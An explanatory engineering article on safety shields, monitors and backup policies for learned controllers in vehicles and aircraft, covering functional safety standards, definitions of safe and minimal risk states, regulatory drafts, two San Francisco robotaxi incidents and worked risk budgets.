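# Safety shields and backup policies for learned controllers: assessment, approval and liability

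## How a shield and a backup policy work, and what functional safety asks of them

A safety shield checks a controller's actions while the system is running and replaces or alters any that could lead to harm. The backup policy is the control behaviour that takes over after such an override, which in a road vehicle usually means braking to a stop. Engineers add the two to systems with a learned controller, one whose behaviour comes at least partly from training on data, such as a neural network that steers a car. They cannot prove that the network will always act safely, so they put a simpler mechanism between it and the car's steering and brakes and try to prove safety properties of that mechanism instead.

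People outside the design team also have to accept the result. An authority may have to approve the product before anyone can sell it, and after an accident a court may want to know why the shield did or did not act.

### Why a learned controller is hard to certify

Certifying a controller means determining that it conforms to a set of criteria or standards. With a conventional controller, engineers write down what it must do and derive the control law from the physics of the machine, and an assessor can compare the two. Hess, Piscol and colleagues (2026) explain in *Safety filters as a means for ensuring functional safety in data-driven control* why this approach fails for learned controllers in traffic and similar settings. Part of the difficulty comes from the setting and would affect any controller. Pedestrians step out unexpectedly, other drivers behave erratically and the weather worsens,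 and these events combine in too many ways for anyone to write a complete specification to check the controller against.

A learned controller's actions depend on its training data, and the situations that matter most for safety are rare and expensive to record. Traffic also keeps changing after training ends. An engineer who inspects a deep neural network finds no readable rule that explains why it braked or failed to brake.

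Testing does not fill the gap. Hess and colleagues cite estimates that showing the level of safety commonly demanded of automated driving would take hundreds of millions of test miles. The bar is comparable in commercial aviation, where a failure counts as "extremely improbable" at about one in a billion flight hours (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022, *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*). Also, once the developer retrains the network, much of the evidence from test miles concerns a controller that is no longer in the vehicle.

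With a shield, the safety proof does not depend on how the learned controller works inside, so engineers can make the controller more complex without redoing the proof. Hobbs and colleagues hold that verifying a shield is generally simpler than verifying a high-performance controller, because the verification need not cover goals such as speed and comfort. Hess and colleagues are less confident. They say that, depending on the number of variables and the uncertainty of the model, the proof can take as much effort as validating the controller itself. Both positions are tenable because the cases differ so much. The proof takes one line of school physics for a single vehicle braking in front of a fixed obstacle, but is a research problem for a car in moving traffic. Hobbs and colleagues advise against a shield where a simple controller could do the whole job, because the shield adds cost and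 more parts that can fail.

### One control cycle

Hess and colleagues give a minimal example of the arrangement. An automated vehicle drives at 6 m/s, about 22 km/h, straight towards an obstacle 8 m ahead, and can brake at no more than 5 m/s². Its learned controller does not react to the obstacle and keeps proposing zero acceleration. Without intervention, the vehicle hits the obstacle at full speed after 1.3 seconds. A vehicle at speed v that brakes at a rate a needs a distance of v²/(2a) to stop, here 36/10 = 3.6 m, so there is a little time to prevent the collision. The example leaves out sensor error, brake delay and other traffic.

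The vehicle's software runs in cycles, and in each one it senses, decides and acts. Suppose a cycle lasts a tenth of a second, in which the vehicle travels 0.6 m. *Runtime Assurance of Aeronautical Products* (Brat and Pai, 2023), a set of NASA recommendations, divides the work among several functions, and the first cycle passes through them as follows.

The sensors report that the vehicle is 8 m from an obstacle and moving at 6 m/s. An input assurance function confirms that these readings are trustworthy and that they reach the right parts of the system. The learned controller proposes zero acceleration. The monitor calculates that this would leave the vehicle 7.4 m from the obstacle, still moving at 6 m/s. From there it could stop in 3.6 m, so the monitor accepts the proposal and the switch passes it to the vehicle. The backup policy, here full braking, is not activated.

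The next six cycles go the same way. After 0.7 seconds the vehicle is 3.8 m from the obstacle, and the controller again proposes zero acceleration. One more cycle would leave 3.2 m, which is too little to stop in. The switch therefore disconnects the learned controller and applies full braking, and the vehicle stops 0.2 m short of the obstacle. The monitor has to judge the state a proposal would lead to, because an override comes too late once the vehicle can no longer stop in time.

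A demand is a situation in which harm would follow unless the shield acts. If the shield lets a vehicle drive on in such a situation, it has missed an activation. Braking hard for an obstacle that isn't there is a needless activation, which can itself cause an accident on a busy road.

Shields differ in when they return control after an override. Hobbs and colleagues call a shield latched if it leaves the backup policy in control until a stated release condition holds, and unlatched if it returns control as soon as the system is back within its safe limits. In the example, an unlatched shield that repeated the same test every cycle would return control when the vehicle had slowed to 2 m/s, let it coast for one cycle and then brake again. Other shields alter the proposed action instead of replacing it, and these typically start earlier and brake more gently. Choosing the rule and proving it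 is a separate mathematical question.

### From Simplex to shields

The arrangement is older than its use with neural networks. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) describes the Simplex architecture, which let factories and defence systems change their software without shutting down. In one anecdote, a research department had raised the yield of a process on a pilot plant, but the line manager would not install the change because the last attempt to modify the control code had stopped production.

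The usual protection at the time was to run copies of the same program on several computers and have them vote on the output. This made upgrades harder, because a new version on a minority of the computers would be outvoted, while a bug in a version on the majority could bring down the system. Simplex allowed the controllers to differ, as long as each met the same requirements on the state of the plant. A trusted safety unit could lock the new software in a safe operating state. At demonstrations, Sha and colleagues invited the audience to put bugs of their choice into the program that balanced an inverted pendulum, and they report that none of the bugs could degrade the control.

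Lui Sha later called the principle "using simplicity to control complexity". Sha gives the Boeing 777 as an example in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*. A sophisticated controller normally flies the aircraft, and a second controller, which uses the well-understood control laws of the Boeing 747, serves as a backup. The first should keep the aircraft within the conditions in which the second could hold it stable. The same rule applies in the braking example, where the learned controller may take any action as long as the brakes can still stop the car.

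The first controller can also be a person. In May 2016 a student pilot in an F-16 passed out in a hard turn, and the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System then rolled the wings level and pulled up, and the aircraft recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground. Hobbs and colleagues class this system as a Simplex design, with the pilot as the untrusted controller.

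Engineers have since applied the pattern to learned controllers. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) traces its use from the testing of new controllers to deep learning, and describes the same three parts throughout: a high-performance controller without safety guarantees, a simple safe controller, and a monitor that decides between them. In the traditional form, the safe controller keeps control permanently once it takes over. In *Neural Simplex Architecture*, Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019) present a design that can return control to the neural controller and retrains it during operation to make it safer. They tested the design on a ground rover in an obstacle field and on an artificial pancreas.

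The word "shield" comes from research on hardware designs too complex to verify in full. In *Shield Synthesis*, Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues (2015) proposed automatically generating a small add-on from a few critical properties. The add-on would monitor the design's inputs and outputs and correct an output only when necessary, changing it as little as possible.

Two years later Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, applied the idea to reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. Such a program has to try actions to find out what they do, so it needs protection during training as well as afterwards. The shield can be placed before the learner, where it supplies a list of safe actions to choose from, or after it, where it lets safe choices through and corrects unsafe ones. In both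 cases engineers compute the shield beforehand from a safety specification and a coarse model of the surroundings, treating the surroundings as an opponent who may make the worst possible move. This type of shield needs no separate backup controller, because the computation admits only states from which some safe action always remains. Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025), in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, note that the guarantee holds relative to the model, so if the model omits something that matters for safety, the shield cannot protect against it.

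Because several fields arrived at the arrangement separately, its parts go by many names.

| Part | Other names in use |
|---|---|
| Shield | safety filter, run time assurance (RTA), sandboxing |
| Learned controller | primary, advanced, nominal, complex or unverified controller |
| Monitor | safety monitor, runtime monitor, watchdog |
| Backup policy | recovery, reversionary, safety or verified controller |

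Some of these names are easy to confuse. Phan and colleagues call the backup the "baseline controller", but Hobbs and colleagues list that phrase among the names for the controller that the shield supervises. A "recovery" controller returns control as soon as it can, whereas a "reversionary" one finishes the task itself. Brat and Pai use "runtime monitoring" for observation alone, and "runtime assurance" when a detection triggers a response such as a warning, a shutdown or a backup function.

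### The vocabulary of functional safety

Anyone who wants a shield accepted has to describe it in the terms of the safety standards. Harm is physical injury or damage to people's health, to property or to the environment. A hazard is a potential source of harm, such as the obstacle in the vehicle's path. Risk combines how severe the harm would be with how probable it is. Functional safety is the part of overall safety that depends on control and protection systems working correctly. It includes an automatic brake but not a crash barrier, though both make a road safer.

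A system can become dangerous because something in it breaks, or because its design or sensing is not good enough for the situation even though it works as built. The standards call the second problem a functional insufficiency. IEC 61508 is the general standard for functional safety, and many industries have based their own standards on it. ISO 26262 covers hazards caused by faults in the electrical and electronic systems of road vehicles. ISO 21448, "Safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF), covers hazards in road vehicles that arise without any fault, from functional insufficiencies or foreseeable misuse. A learned controller that drives at an obstacle because its training never prepared it for one has a functional insufficiency, so ISO 21448 applies. The shield that guards against this consists of hardware and software that can fail, so ISO 26262 applies to it as well.

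An integrity level grades the rigour and reliability required of a safety function. IEC 61508 defines safety integrity levels (SIL) from 1 to 4, and ISO 26262 defines automotive safety integrity levels (ASIL) from A to D. The operational design domain is the stated set of conditions in which an automated system is meant to operate, such as certain roads in dry weather by day. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Type approval is approval of a product type by an authority before sale, rather than certification by the manufacturer. The European Union has had a type-approval procedure for automated driving systems since 2022.

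Hess and colleagues draw one requirement out of these standards: developers must reduce risk to an acceptable level and be able to demonstrate it. They break the quantity down into four factors, which multiply:

- how often the hazardous behaviour occurs (the controller fails to react);
- how probable it is that this leads to a critical event (an obstacle lies ahead at that moment);
- how probable it is that nothing brings the event under control;
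- how probable it is that severe harm follows.

A shield reduces the third factor but does not make the controller fail less often. In the ideal case, it reduces that factor, and therefore the whole product, to zero. According to Hess and colleagues, this requires engineers to know all the harmful states and possible disturbances, and sensors to measure the state accurately. Neither condition holds on a real road, so in practice the factor shrinks but does not reach zero. The engineers must also have identified the hazard, since a shield that guards against obstacles does not protect against a hazard missing from the analysis.

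Newer documents on artificial intelligence recommend this arrangement almost by name. According to Hess and colleagues, the technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469 favours monitoring combined with a switch to a backup system, and ISO/PAS 8800, on artificial intelligence in road vehicles, requires supervisory and limiting logic that may include backup functions without any AI. For aircraft, Brat and Pai add that the shield should be simpler than the controller it supervises, must not create hazards of its own, and must be developed with a rigour that matches the worst outcome it is meant to prevent. They also insist that the developer must still assure the learned controller when there is a shield.

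## Defining the safe state

In the braking example, the backup policy left the car standing 0.2 m short of an obstacle, which was acceptable because the example contained no other traffic. The same stop could kill someone if a lorry were close behind or the car had just rounded a blind bend. Anyone who builds or assesses a shield therefore needs a written description of the condition the backup policy should reach, and a reason to believe that people are acceptably safe while the system is in it.

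### Safe state, safe set and minimal risk condition

IEC 61508 defines a safe state as the state of the equipment in which safety is achieved, and safety as freedom from unacceptable risk. ISO 26262 defines a safe state as an operating mode, in case of a failure, without an unreasonable level of risk. Both definitions set a threshold for risk, and neither mentions standing still. A note in IEC 61508 adds that equipment may pass through several intermediate safe states before the final one, and that some safe states last only while the equipment is continuously controlled. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (Brettin, Salem and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar definition for road vehicles, a state in which the system "does not pose an unreasonable risk".

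The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* governs the approval of fully automated vehicles in the EU. As adopted in 2022, it defines a risk as unreasonable if the overall level of risk to occupants and other road users is higher than with a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations. Because this test concerns overall risk, a vehicle that makes a few badly placed stops does not necessarily fail it.

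In control theory, the safe set is defined on a mathematical model of the system. It contains only harmless states, and from each of them some available action keeps the system inside the set. For the braking car, a state consists of the speed v and the distance d to the obstacle, and the safe set contains every pair for which v²/(2a) ≤ d, where a is the maximum braking deceleration. At 6 m/s, the car is inside the set when it is 8 m from the obstacle and outside it at 3.2 m. This basic definition only determines whether a state is in the set and does not account for the probability or severity of harm.

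A car can be in the safe set while driving towards an obstacle 8 m away, which is not where an engineer would want a trip to end. More dangerously, a stopped car remains in the safe set even in a motorway lane at night, because the model includes no traffic from behind. Engineers can add a following vehicle to the model, but they must then make an assumption about how quickly its driver reacts.

The minimal risk condition applies only to vehicles. SAE International, an engineering society, defines it in its standard J3016 as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. The EU definition is nearly the same. Neither requires the remaining risk to be acceptable, or even to be the lowest possible. In January 2020 BSI, the British standards body, still defined the condition as one in which the likelihood of a collision "is minimised",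 but by June it had changed the wording to reducing the risk (BSI, *Minimal risk condition*, 2020).

In *Automated vehicles*, Kröger and Brettin (2026) describe a minimal risk condition as the least risky state for the current situation, which is not necessarily a safe one. Brettin and colleagues likewise say that a minimal risk condition is not a safe state if its risk exceeds the accepted threshold. The EU text obscures this distinction by defining the manoeuvre that leads to a minimal risk condition as stopping the vehicle "in a safe condition (i.e. minimal risk conditions)".

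A weak automated driving system can also make a poor stop look like the best one available. A post from the Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022) therefore splits the term in two. The *attainable* condition is the best achievable given the limits of the automated driving system, the rest of the vehicle and the surroundings. The *expected* condition leaves out the automated driving system's limits. Suppose a car has working brakes and steering and a wide, empty shoulder beside it, but its backup policy cannot change lanes. Its attainable condition is a stop in the lane, and its expected condition is a stop on the shoulder. According to the post, J3016 defines the attainable condition, but people often use the term for the expected one. An assessor should ask for both, because the difference between them shows what the backup policy cannot do.

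### Why the learned component has no safe state of its own

Hardware engineers can often choose a safe output for a single part. For example, a spring closes a gas valve when the power fails, and a closed valve is safe in almost any situation. A neural network that steers a car has no such output. It can do harm only through the car, so whether an output is safe depends on what the car is doing at that moment.

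When a shield rejects the network's output, it can ignore, limit or freeze that output. Freezing the steering angle for a moment is harmless on a straight road. But if a car leaves a bend of 200 m radius at 20 m/s (72 km/h) with its steering frozen in the turn, it is about 0.25 m to the side of its proper path after half a second and about 4 m after two seconds, which is more than a lane width. Limiting the speed to 30 km/h is sensible in a side street but risks a rear-end collision on a motorway. Ignoring the output works only if something else is ready to control the car. The specification therefore has to define the safe state for the whole vehicle, because a condition such as "the network outputs zero" does not ensure that the vehicle is safe.

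Machines differ in how easily they can stop. In an industrial press, cutting the drive and applying the brake ends most of the danger. Brettin and colleagues would class this as *fail-safe*, meaning that the system stops performing its function and moves to a well-defined condition that keeps it in a safe state. The specification still needs some care, because a heavy ram can sink if the brake does not hold it, and a worker whose hand is trapped needs the press to open.

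An aircraft in the air has no state that stays safe without further control. The automatic recovery that saved the unconscious F-16 pilot ended with level wings and a climb, which was safe only as long as someone or something kept flying the aircraft. For an aircraft without a pilot, the final safe state is on the ground and may be many minutes away. Until then, the aircraft must be at least *fail-degraded*, meaning that it still performs its function, though less well, and stays in a safe state.

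A walking robot falls over if someone cuts the power, so the usual emergency stop creates a hazard for anyone standing next to it. The robot's final safe state might be sitting with the motors off, which it can reach only if the motors, power supply and balance control keep working for a few more seconds. IEC 60204-1, the standard for the electrical equipment of machines, distinguishes a stop that removes power immediately from one that brings the machine to rest under power and then removes it. A specification for the robot would name standing in balance as an intermediate state and sitting without power as the final one.

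### Where a road vehicle can stop

A road vehicle can stop within seconds, but its safety then depends partly on where it stops. ISO 23793-1 (ISO, 2024) sorts minimal risk manoeuvres into stops in the traffic lane and stops on the road shoulder. It gives test procedures for the two simplest types, a straight stop and a stop that stays within the lane.

Stopping in the lane demands the least of the vehicle because it is quick, involves no crossing of other traffic, and remains possible when the side and rear sensors have failed. But the car then stands where other drivers expect to keep moving. An earlier study by several of the teleoperation paper's researchers simulated a remotely driven car that loses its connection on an urban road and brakes in a straight line with another vehicle behind it. The study varied the braking rate and the following driver's reaction time, and concluded that,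 on its assumptions, this fallback can be considered unsafe. Brettin and colleagues add that a vehicle that brakes without analysing its surroundings is not performing a minimal risk manoeuvre, although it may reach a minimal risk condition by luck.

Pulling over gets the car out of traffic and gives occupants and rescuers more room. But the car has to find a free space, detect what is beside and behind it, and steer across other road users' paths, possibly with the same fault that made it stop. China's mandatory standard GB 44721:2026 requires Level 3 systems, which rely on a human to take over on request, to be capable of changing lanes on the way to a stop if the human does not respond. GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulations, dates the standard to 30 July 2026. The requirement applies to new vehicle types from July 2027.

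The third option is to continue at reduced ability, for instance at low speed to the next exit or car park. This can lead to the best final position but requires the longest drive in an impaired vehicle. The developer has to show what the vehicle can still do, and Kröger and Brettin point to research on restricted operational design domains that would define this in advance, such as driving more slowly in freezing conditions. The EU rules allow a limited form of this option after a stop, when an operator on board, or a remote one if it is safe, may ask the automated driving system to move the vehicle to a better place nearby at no more than 6 km/h.

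The best option depends on why the vehicle is stopping. Kröger and Brettin list nearly 30 reasons in three groups: failures within the operational design domain, such as a sensor fault or sudden ice; reaching the limits of that domain; and events the designers did not consider. A car with a failed side sensor should probably stay in its lane, whereas one that has only reached the edge of its mapped area can drive to a lay-by. A specification that sets the same target for every reason will be wrong for some of them.

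The safe state must also be reachable from everywhere the vehicle may drive. Brettin and colleagues describe an automated vehicle that meets a construction site it cannot handle and calls a remote operator to guide it through. If the connection fails halfway, the operator can no longer control the vehicle and the automated driving system is outside the conditions it was designed for, so neither can perform a proper minimal risk manoeuvre. They propose allowing remote operation only where a dedicated system on the vehicle could still perform that manoeuvre.

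According to earlier research summarised by Kröger and Brettin, whether a stop is acceptable depends on how often vehicles stop, how risky the position is and how quickly someone resolves the situation. The simplest model multiplies the frequency of stops, their duration and the crash rate while stopped. Suppose, with invented figures, that a vehicle stops in its lane once in 10,000 hours of driving and stays there for half an hour, and that standing there causes one serious crash per 1,000 hours. The stops then cause 1/10,000 × 0.5 × 1/1,000 serious crashes per hour of driving, or one in 20 million hours. This rate falls to a fifth if a recovery crew arrives after six minutes instead of thirty, and rises tenfold if needless shield activations make stops ten times as frequent.

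### What the UN rules of 2026 leave open

According to GlobalAutoRegs, the United Nations forum for vehicle rules adopted UN Regulation No. 185 on automated driving systems in June 2026. The regulation's term for the safe state is "mitigated risk condition". Late in the drafting, a proposal listed by GlobalAutoRegs replaced the remaining references to a "minimal risk manoeuvre" in one annex with "fallback to a mitigated risk condition". "Mitigated" is more accurate than "minimal" because it means only that the risk has been reduced.

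The proposed guidance to the regulation describes the condition as a vehicle that has stopped fully, with the parking brake applied and possibly the hazard lights on. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, the regulation specifies when a vehicle must reach this condition but not how or where. The guidance's examples range from stopping in the lane to driving to the nearest parking spot. In September 2026 Canada proposed calling these "possible vehicle resting positions" and requiring the system to select a mitigated risk condition as well as attempt to reach it. A British paper from the same month, also listed by GlobalAutoRegs, still includes the definition itself among the open questions.

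The regulation distinguishes features that can hand over to a human, the fallback user, from features that do not rely on one. Draft guidance suggested that features that do not rely on a fallback user could meet a lower standard when they stop. SAE's April 2026 comment, *ADS guidance and interpretation*, rejects this. After leaving the operational design domain, both types must aim to stop in a safe location that complies with traffic rules.

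But the regulation does not say which locations are unsafe, as SAE points out in another comment from April. SAE's *ADS* (2026) concerns the duty to report cases in which a vehicle fails to reach a mitigated risk condition when it needs to. SAE notes that the text does not require a report when a vehicle reaches the condition in an unsafe location or, under this heading, when conflicts occur along the way. SAE is reading the text correctly if the condition means only "stopped, with reduced risk". The result is awkward, because a vehicle that stops just beyond a blind crest counts as a success as long as nothing hits it.

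In July 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs, the working group removed the provisions on the chosen stop location from the draft guidance and left for later the situations in which that location may have contributed to a collision. It added a different example of failure, in which the system does not move to a safe state in the way the manufacturer has defined in the safety case. The standard is therefore the manufacturer's own specification. If that specification requires only "a stop in the lane", the vehicle will meet it almost anywhere.

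### Two cases from San Francisco

On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless vehicle operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise vehicle braked, hit her and stopped. It then pulled over, dragging her about 20 feet at less than 8 mph.

The law firm Quinn Emanuel investigated the crash for Cruise's board and published its report in January 2024, with technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent. The automated driving system had mistaken the impact for a side collision, after which it was programmed to pull out of traffic. A left-side camera captured the pedestrian's legs, but the software did not classify or track her. Cruise recalled 950 vehicles and described the defect to the US road-safety regulator as pulling over after a collision when the vehicle should have remained stationary.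 It estimated that, without a software update, a similar crash with a risk of serious injury could recur once every 10 to 100 million miles.

Pulling over is a reasonable default, and after a scrape at the side it may well have been right. The mistake was to make the choice depend on a classification that could be wrong, when one possible error was much worse than the other. The vehicle had already stopped. A rule that it may move again after a collision only once someone has confirmed that nobody is under it would have prevented the dragging, regardless of how the system classified the collision.

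The UN rules now contain something close to this. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), a US industry group, quotes a draft requirement that a vehicle should respond to a collision by "remaining stationary unless directed by a road safety agent", such as a police officer. The group objects that this seems to assume an agent will be nearby, which is often untrue in the United States. The objection is strong after a light scrape in a fast lane, where waiting for the police adds danger, but much weaker when the vehicle cannot rule out that it has hit a person.

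The second case involved many vehicles and no such classification error. On 20 December 2025 a power outage darkened traffic lights across much of San Francisco, and Waymo's driverless taxis stood still at junctions, adding to the congestion. According to the account Waymo published three days later, its vehicles treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes ask remote staff to confirm that it is safe to go. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but the outage produced so many requests at once that a backlog built up and some vehicles waited for an answer while traffic queued around them. Waymo suspended the service and announced that it would give its vehicles information about power outages so that they could proceed more decisively.

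These waits may not have been minimal risk conditions, since the vehicles were supposed to continue their trips, but that made no difference to the people stuck behind them. Having a single car wait half a minute for confirmation is cautious, and the designers evidently assumed that such requests would come one at a time. But a power cut, a storm or a faulty software update can stop a large part of a fleet within minutes, and all of the stopped vehicles then depend on the same few people to release them.

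Kröger and Brettin doubt that remote operators can handle this even in ordinary circumstances. An operator may have to support several vehicles at once, with incomplete data, after a long period with nothing to do. Kröger and Brettin consider errors rather likely, though they expect fewer as operators gain experience.

### A template for the specification

Most rules and standards concentrate on reaching the stop and contain little on ending it. The EU regulation lets a vehicle leave a minimal risk condition only after the automated driving system's self-checks, an operator, or both have confirmed that the cause is gone. ISO 23793-1 is stricter and always requires human interaction. Kröger and Brettin find no information on what should happen if the cause cannot be removed. If the system cannot move the vehicle itself, German rules let the remote operator suggest another manoeuvre, whereas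 Swiss rules allow only a driver on the spot to move it.

The template below therefore covers staying in the safe state and leaving it in as much detail as stopping. Developers should fill it in separately for each kind of entry condition, and always for a collision. They should also state how many vehicles can be in the safe state at once before response times exceed those promised. The examples are for an automated shuttle that drives at up to 40 km/h in a city. The figures are illustrative, and a real specification would have to justify each of them.

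| Field | Example 1: sensor fault | Example 2: collision |
|---|---|---|
| **Entry condition:** what triggers the move to the safe state, and what must still work | One forward camera fails. Brakes, steering and the side sensors still work. | Any contact that the vehicle cannot confirm as harmless. Brakes still work. |
| **Target:** position and condition of the whole vehicle, with a second choice | At the kerb, parking brake and hazard lights on. Second choice: in the lane, but never on a junction, pedestrian crossing or railway track. | Stationary where the vehicle first comes to rest, parking brake and hazard lights on. No pulling over. |
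| **Time limit:** longest time from entry to target | 60 seconds to the kerb. If the shuttle finds no space by then, 6 more seconds to stop in the lane, or to clear a prohibited place first at walking pace. | 3 seconds from contact. |
| **Maximum stay:** how long the condition remains acceptable, and what happens then | Two hours at the kerb, 15 minutes in the lane. A recovery crew must arrive before the limit. | No automatic limit. Emergency services decide when the vehicle may move. |
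| **Exit:** who or what confirms that the vehicle may leave | The self-check passes and the remote operator confirms that the cause is gone. If nobody answers, the vehicle stays and the recovery crew takes it away. | A person at the scene confirms that nobody is under the vehicle or touching it. A remote view is not enough. |
| **Who is told:** recipients, and how soon | Passengers at once; the remote operator within 5 seconds; the police if the shuttle is still in the lane after 2 minutes. | Emergency services, the remote operator and passengers at once; the manufacturer's safety team the same day, with the recorded data. |

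## Dividing the safety requirement between the learned controller and the shield

A specification of the safe state describes where a vehicle should end up, but not how often the shield may fail to get it there. Engineers set that failure rate by working backwards. They start from the amount of harm that people will tolerate, estimate how often the learned controller will create danger, and require the shield to be reliable enough to keep harm within that limit. If they overestimate the controller's safety, they set the shield's requirement too low, and the shield can pass all its tests without being reliable enough.

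### From the hazard to the shield's share

IEC 61508 gives the order of the steps, and *IEC 61508 Viewpoint on System Safety in the Transport Sector* (Fowler, 2022) applies them to pedestrians crossing a busy road. The analysis starts with the "equipment under control", which creates the hazard, and the system that normally controls it. In Fowler's example, the equipment is the flow of traffic and the control system is the drivers' own efforts to avoid hitting anyone. For a driverless shuttle, they are the vehicle and its learned controller.

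Engineers leave the shield out of this first analysis. They list the hazardous events that could occur in normal operation, in unusual conditions and after faults, and estimate the risk without any protection. Fowler complains that safety work in rail and air traffic management often concentrates on how the protection might fail. Such work cannot show whether the whole system is safe, because a protective function that never breaks down may still reduce the risk too little. For example, a perfectly reliable shield that watches only the lane ahead does not protect a cyclist beside a turning shuttle.

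The engineers then need a tolerable rate of harm. Accident statistics inform this choice but do not settle it. In a technical brief on its evaluation framework, NVIDIA, which supplies chips and software for automated vehicles, puts the fatality rate of human driving at one per 1 million to 10 million hours, depending on the region. It says developers often apply a rough factor of ten to allow for impaired drivers and other uncertainties, which gives a target between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁸ per hour. NVIDIA offers these figures as an illustration and says the right target is debated. The total the developer chooses must cover every hazard of the vehicle, so a single hazard gets only part of it.

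The engineers then decide how much credit to give the learned controller (how rarely they may assume it creates a dangerous situation). Dividing the tolerable rate of harm by the rate of dangerous situations gives the share of those situations that may end in harm, and the shield has to prevent harm in the rest.

### The limit on credit for an ordinary control system

IEC 61508 limits the credit a control system can receive if its developers did not build it as a safety-related system. Under clause 7.5.2.5 of Part 1 (2010 edition), which Fowler quotes, the control system counts as safety-related and has to meet the standard's requirements if the developer claims fewer than 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures per hour for a single function. To avoid this, the developer must follow clause 7.5.2.6, support the claimed failure rate with data, and claim a rate no lower than 10⁻⁵ per hour. HSE, Britain's workplace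 safety regulator, uses the same limit in its guidance for sites with major chemical hazards.

At a rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour, a single machine has one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours, or about 11 years of continuous operation. A fleet of 1,000 shuttles that each run ten hours a day has one every ten days.

The limit applies to what the developer may claim, and a learned controller may well perform better in practice. But the lowest integrity level begins at exactly this rate, so claiming a better rate would mean claiming an integrity level without having done the work for it. If a controller performs worse than the limit, for example by creating danger once in 100 hours, the developer may claim only its actual rate.

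The IEC, which publishes the standard, once summarised the conditions for leaving a control system undesignated, and the summary survives on a support page of the automation company Omron. Its text dates from 2005 and cites the clause by an older number, 7.5.2.4. The developer has to:

- allow for a dangerous failure rate higher than 10⁻⁵ per hour;
- demonstrate that the control system achieves the rate allowed for;
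- determine all its reasonably foreseeable dangerous failure modes;
- keep it separate from and independent of every safety-related system.

A learned controller can easily meet the first condition, and the second is manageable if the claimed rate is modest, because frequent failures soon show up in driving records. The third is much harder. Rueß and Burton (2022) explain in *Safe AI* that engineers traditionally model how each component can fail and trace the consequences through the system. A neural network can fail on an input that differs only slightly from one it handles correctly, so a list of its failure modes will probably be incomplete. A developer can partly avoid this problem by describing failures by their effect on the vehicle, such as "brakes too late" or "steers out of the lane", which produces a short list that the shield also needs.

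### Integrity levels and the frequency of demands

IEC 61508 has two scales for safety integrity levels, and which one applies depends on how often the safety function has to act. Fowler combines them in one table, given here with its limits written in words.

| SIL | High demand or continuous: dangerous failures per hour | Low demand: probability of dangerous failure at each demand |
|---|---|---|
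| 4 | from 10⁻⁹ to under 10⁻⁸ | from 10⁻⁵ to under 10⁻⁴ |
| 3 | from 10⁻⁸ to under 10⁻⁷ | from 10⁻⁴ to under 10⁻³ |
| 2 | from 10⁻⁷ to under 10⁻⁶ | from 10⁻³ to under 10⁻² |
| 1 | from 10⁻⁶ to under 10⁻⁵ | from 10⁻² to under 10⁻¹ |

According to HSE, low demand means the function has to act no more than once a year. The distinction matters because a broken safety device does no harm until it is needed. If a device fails on average once in a million hours and a technician tests it once a year, a fault goes unnoticed for half a year on average. The chance that the device is broken at any given moment is therefore about 10⁻⁶ per hour × 4,380 hours, or 0.44%. If a demand comes once in ten years, the device's faults lead to harm about once in 20 million hours.

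If the same device faces a demand every 100 hours, the next demand after a fault almost always comes before the next annual test, so nearly every fault ends in harm. The rate of harm is then close to the failure rate of one in a million hours, 20 times the earlier rate. The device would reach SIL 2 on the low-demand scale but only SIL 1 on the high-demand scale. A supplier who offers a "SIL 2" component for a shield should therefore say which scale applies and how often the component needs testing.

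Fowler points out that the standard defines an integrity level as a property of a safety function, not of a piece of equipment. The same computer may be adequate for one function at SIL 2 and inadequate for another.

### A worked budget

Hess and colleagues' four factors turn these steps into a calculation. Written as a formula, their acceptance criterion is

A = P(S|C) × P(C|E) × P(E|HB) × R(HB).

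The shield lowers only P(C|E), the probability that nothing brings a critical event under control. Of the other terms, R(HB) is the rate of hazardous behaviour, P(E|HB) is the probability that this behaviour leads to a critical event, and P(S|C) is the probability that an uncontrolled event causes severe harm.

Suppose that a shuttle's learned controller fails to react to its surroundings once an hour, and that in one out of 100 such failures an obstacle is close enough to hit. The demand rate, which is the product of R(HB) and P(E|HB), is then one critical event per 100 hours, or 10⁻² per hour. P(S|C) is 1 because a demand is defined as an event that ends in harm unless the shield acts.

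If the tolerable rate of harm for this hazard is 10⁻⁷ per hour and the engineers reserve 10⁻⁸ of it for faults in the shield's hardware, 9 × 10⁻⁸ per hour remains. Dividing this by 10⁻² demands per hour gives 9 × 10⁻⁶, so the shield may miss at most 9 in a million demands.

If the developer claims the lowest demand rate that IEC 61508 permits, 10⁻⁵ per hour, the same calculation would let the shield miss 9 demands in a thousand. That target is a thousand times less strict, so developers have a strong motive to claim the limit. The assessor should ask for the measured demand rate before examining the rest of the budget.

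The figure of 9 in a million has to cover both cases where the shield does nothing and cases where it acts but does not help, such as when braking starts too late or the backup policy steers into a second obstacle. Fowler suggests using a single failure probability for both. For the shuttle, a "miss" therefore means any demand that still ends in harm while the hardware is working.

The risk budget must also cover needless activations. Fowler treats the harm from a safety function that operates when it should not as a new risk, one that would not exist without the function. If the shuttle brakes hard without cause once in 1,000 hours, and one such stop in 100,000 leads to a serious rear-end collision, this adds 10⁻⁸ per hour. The shield may then miss only 8 in a million demands. Making the shield more sensitive reduces misses but increases the risk from needless braking, so beyond some point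 it makes the vehicle more dangerous.

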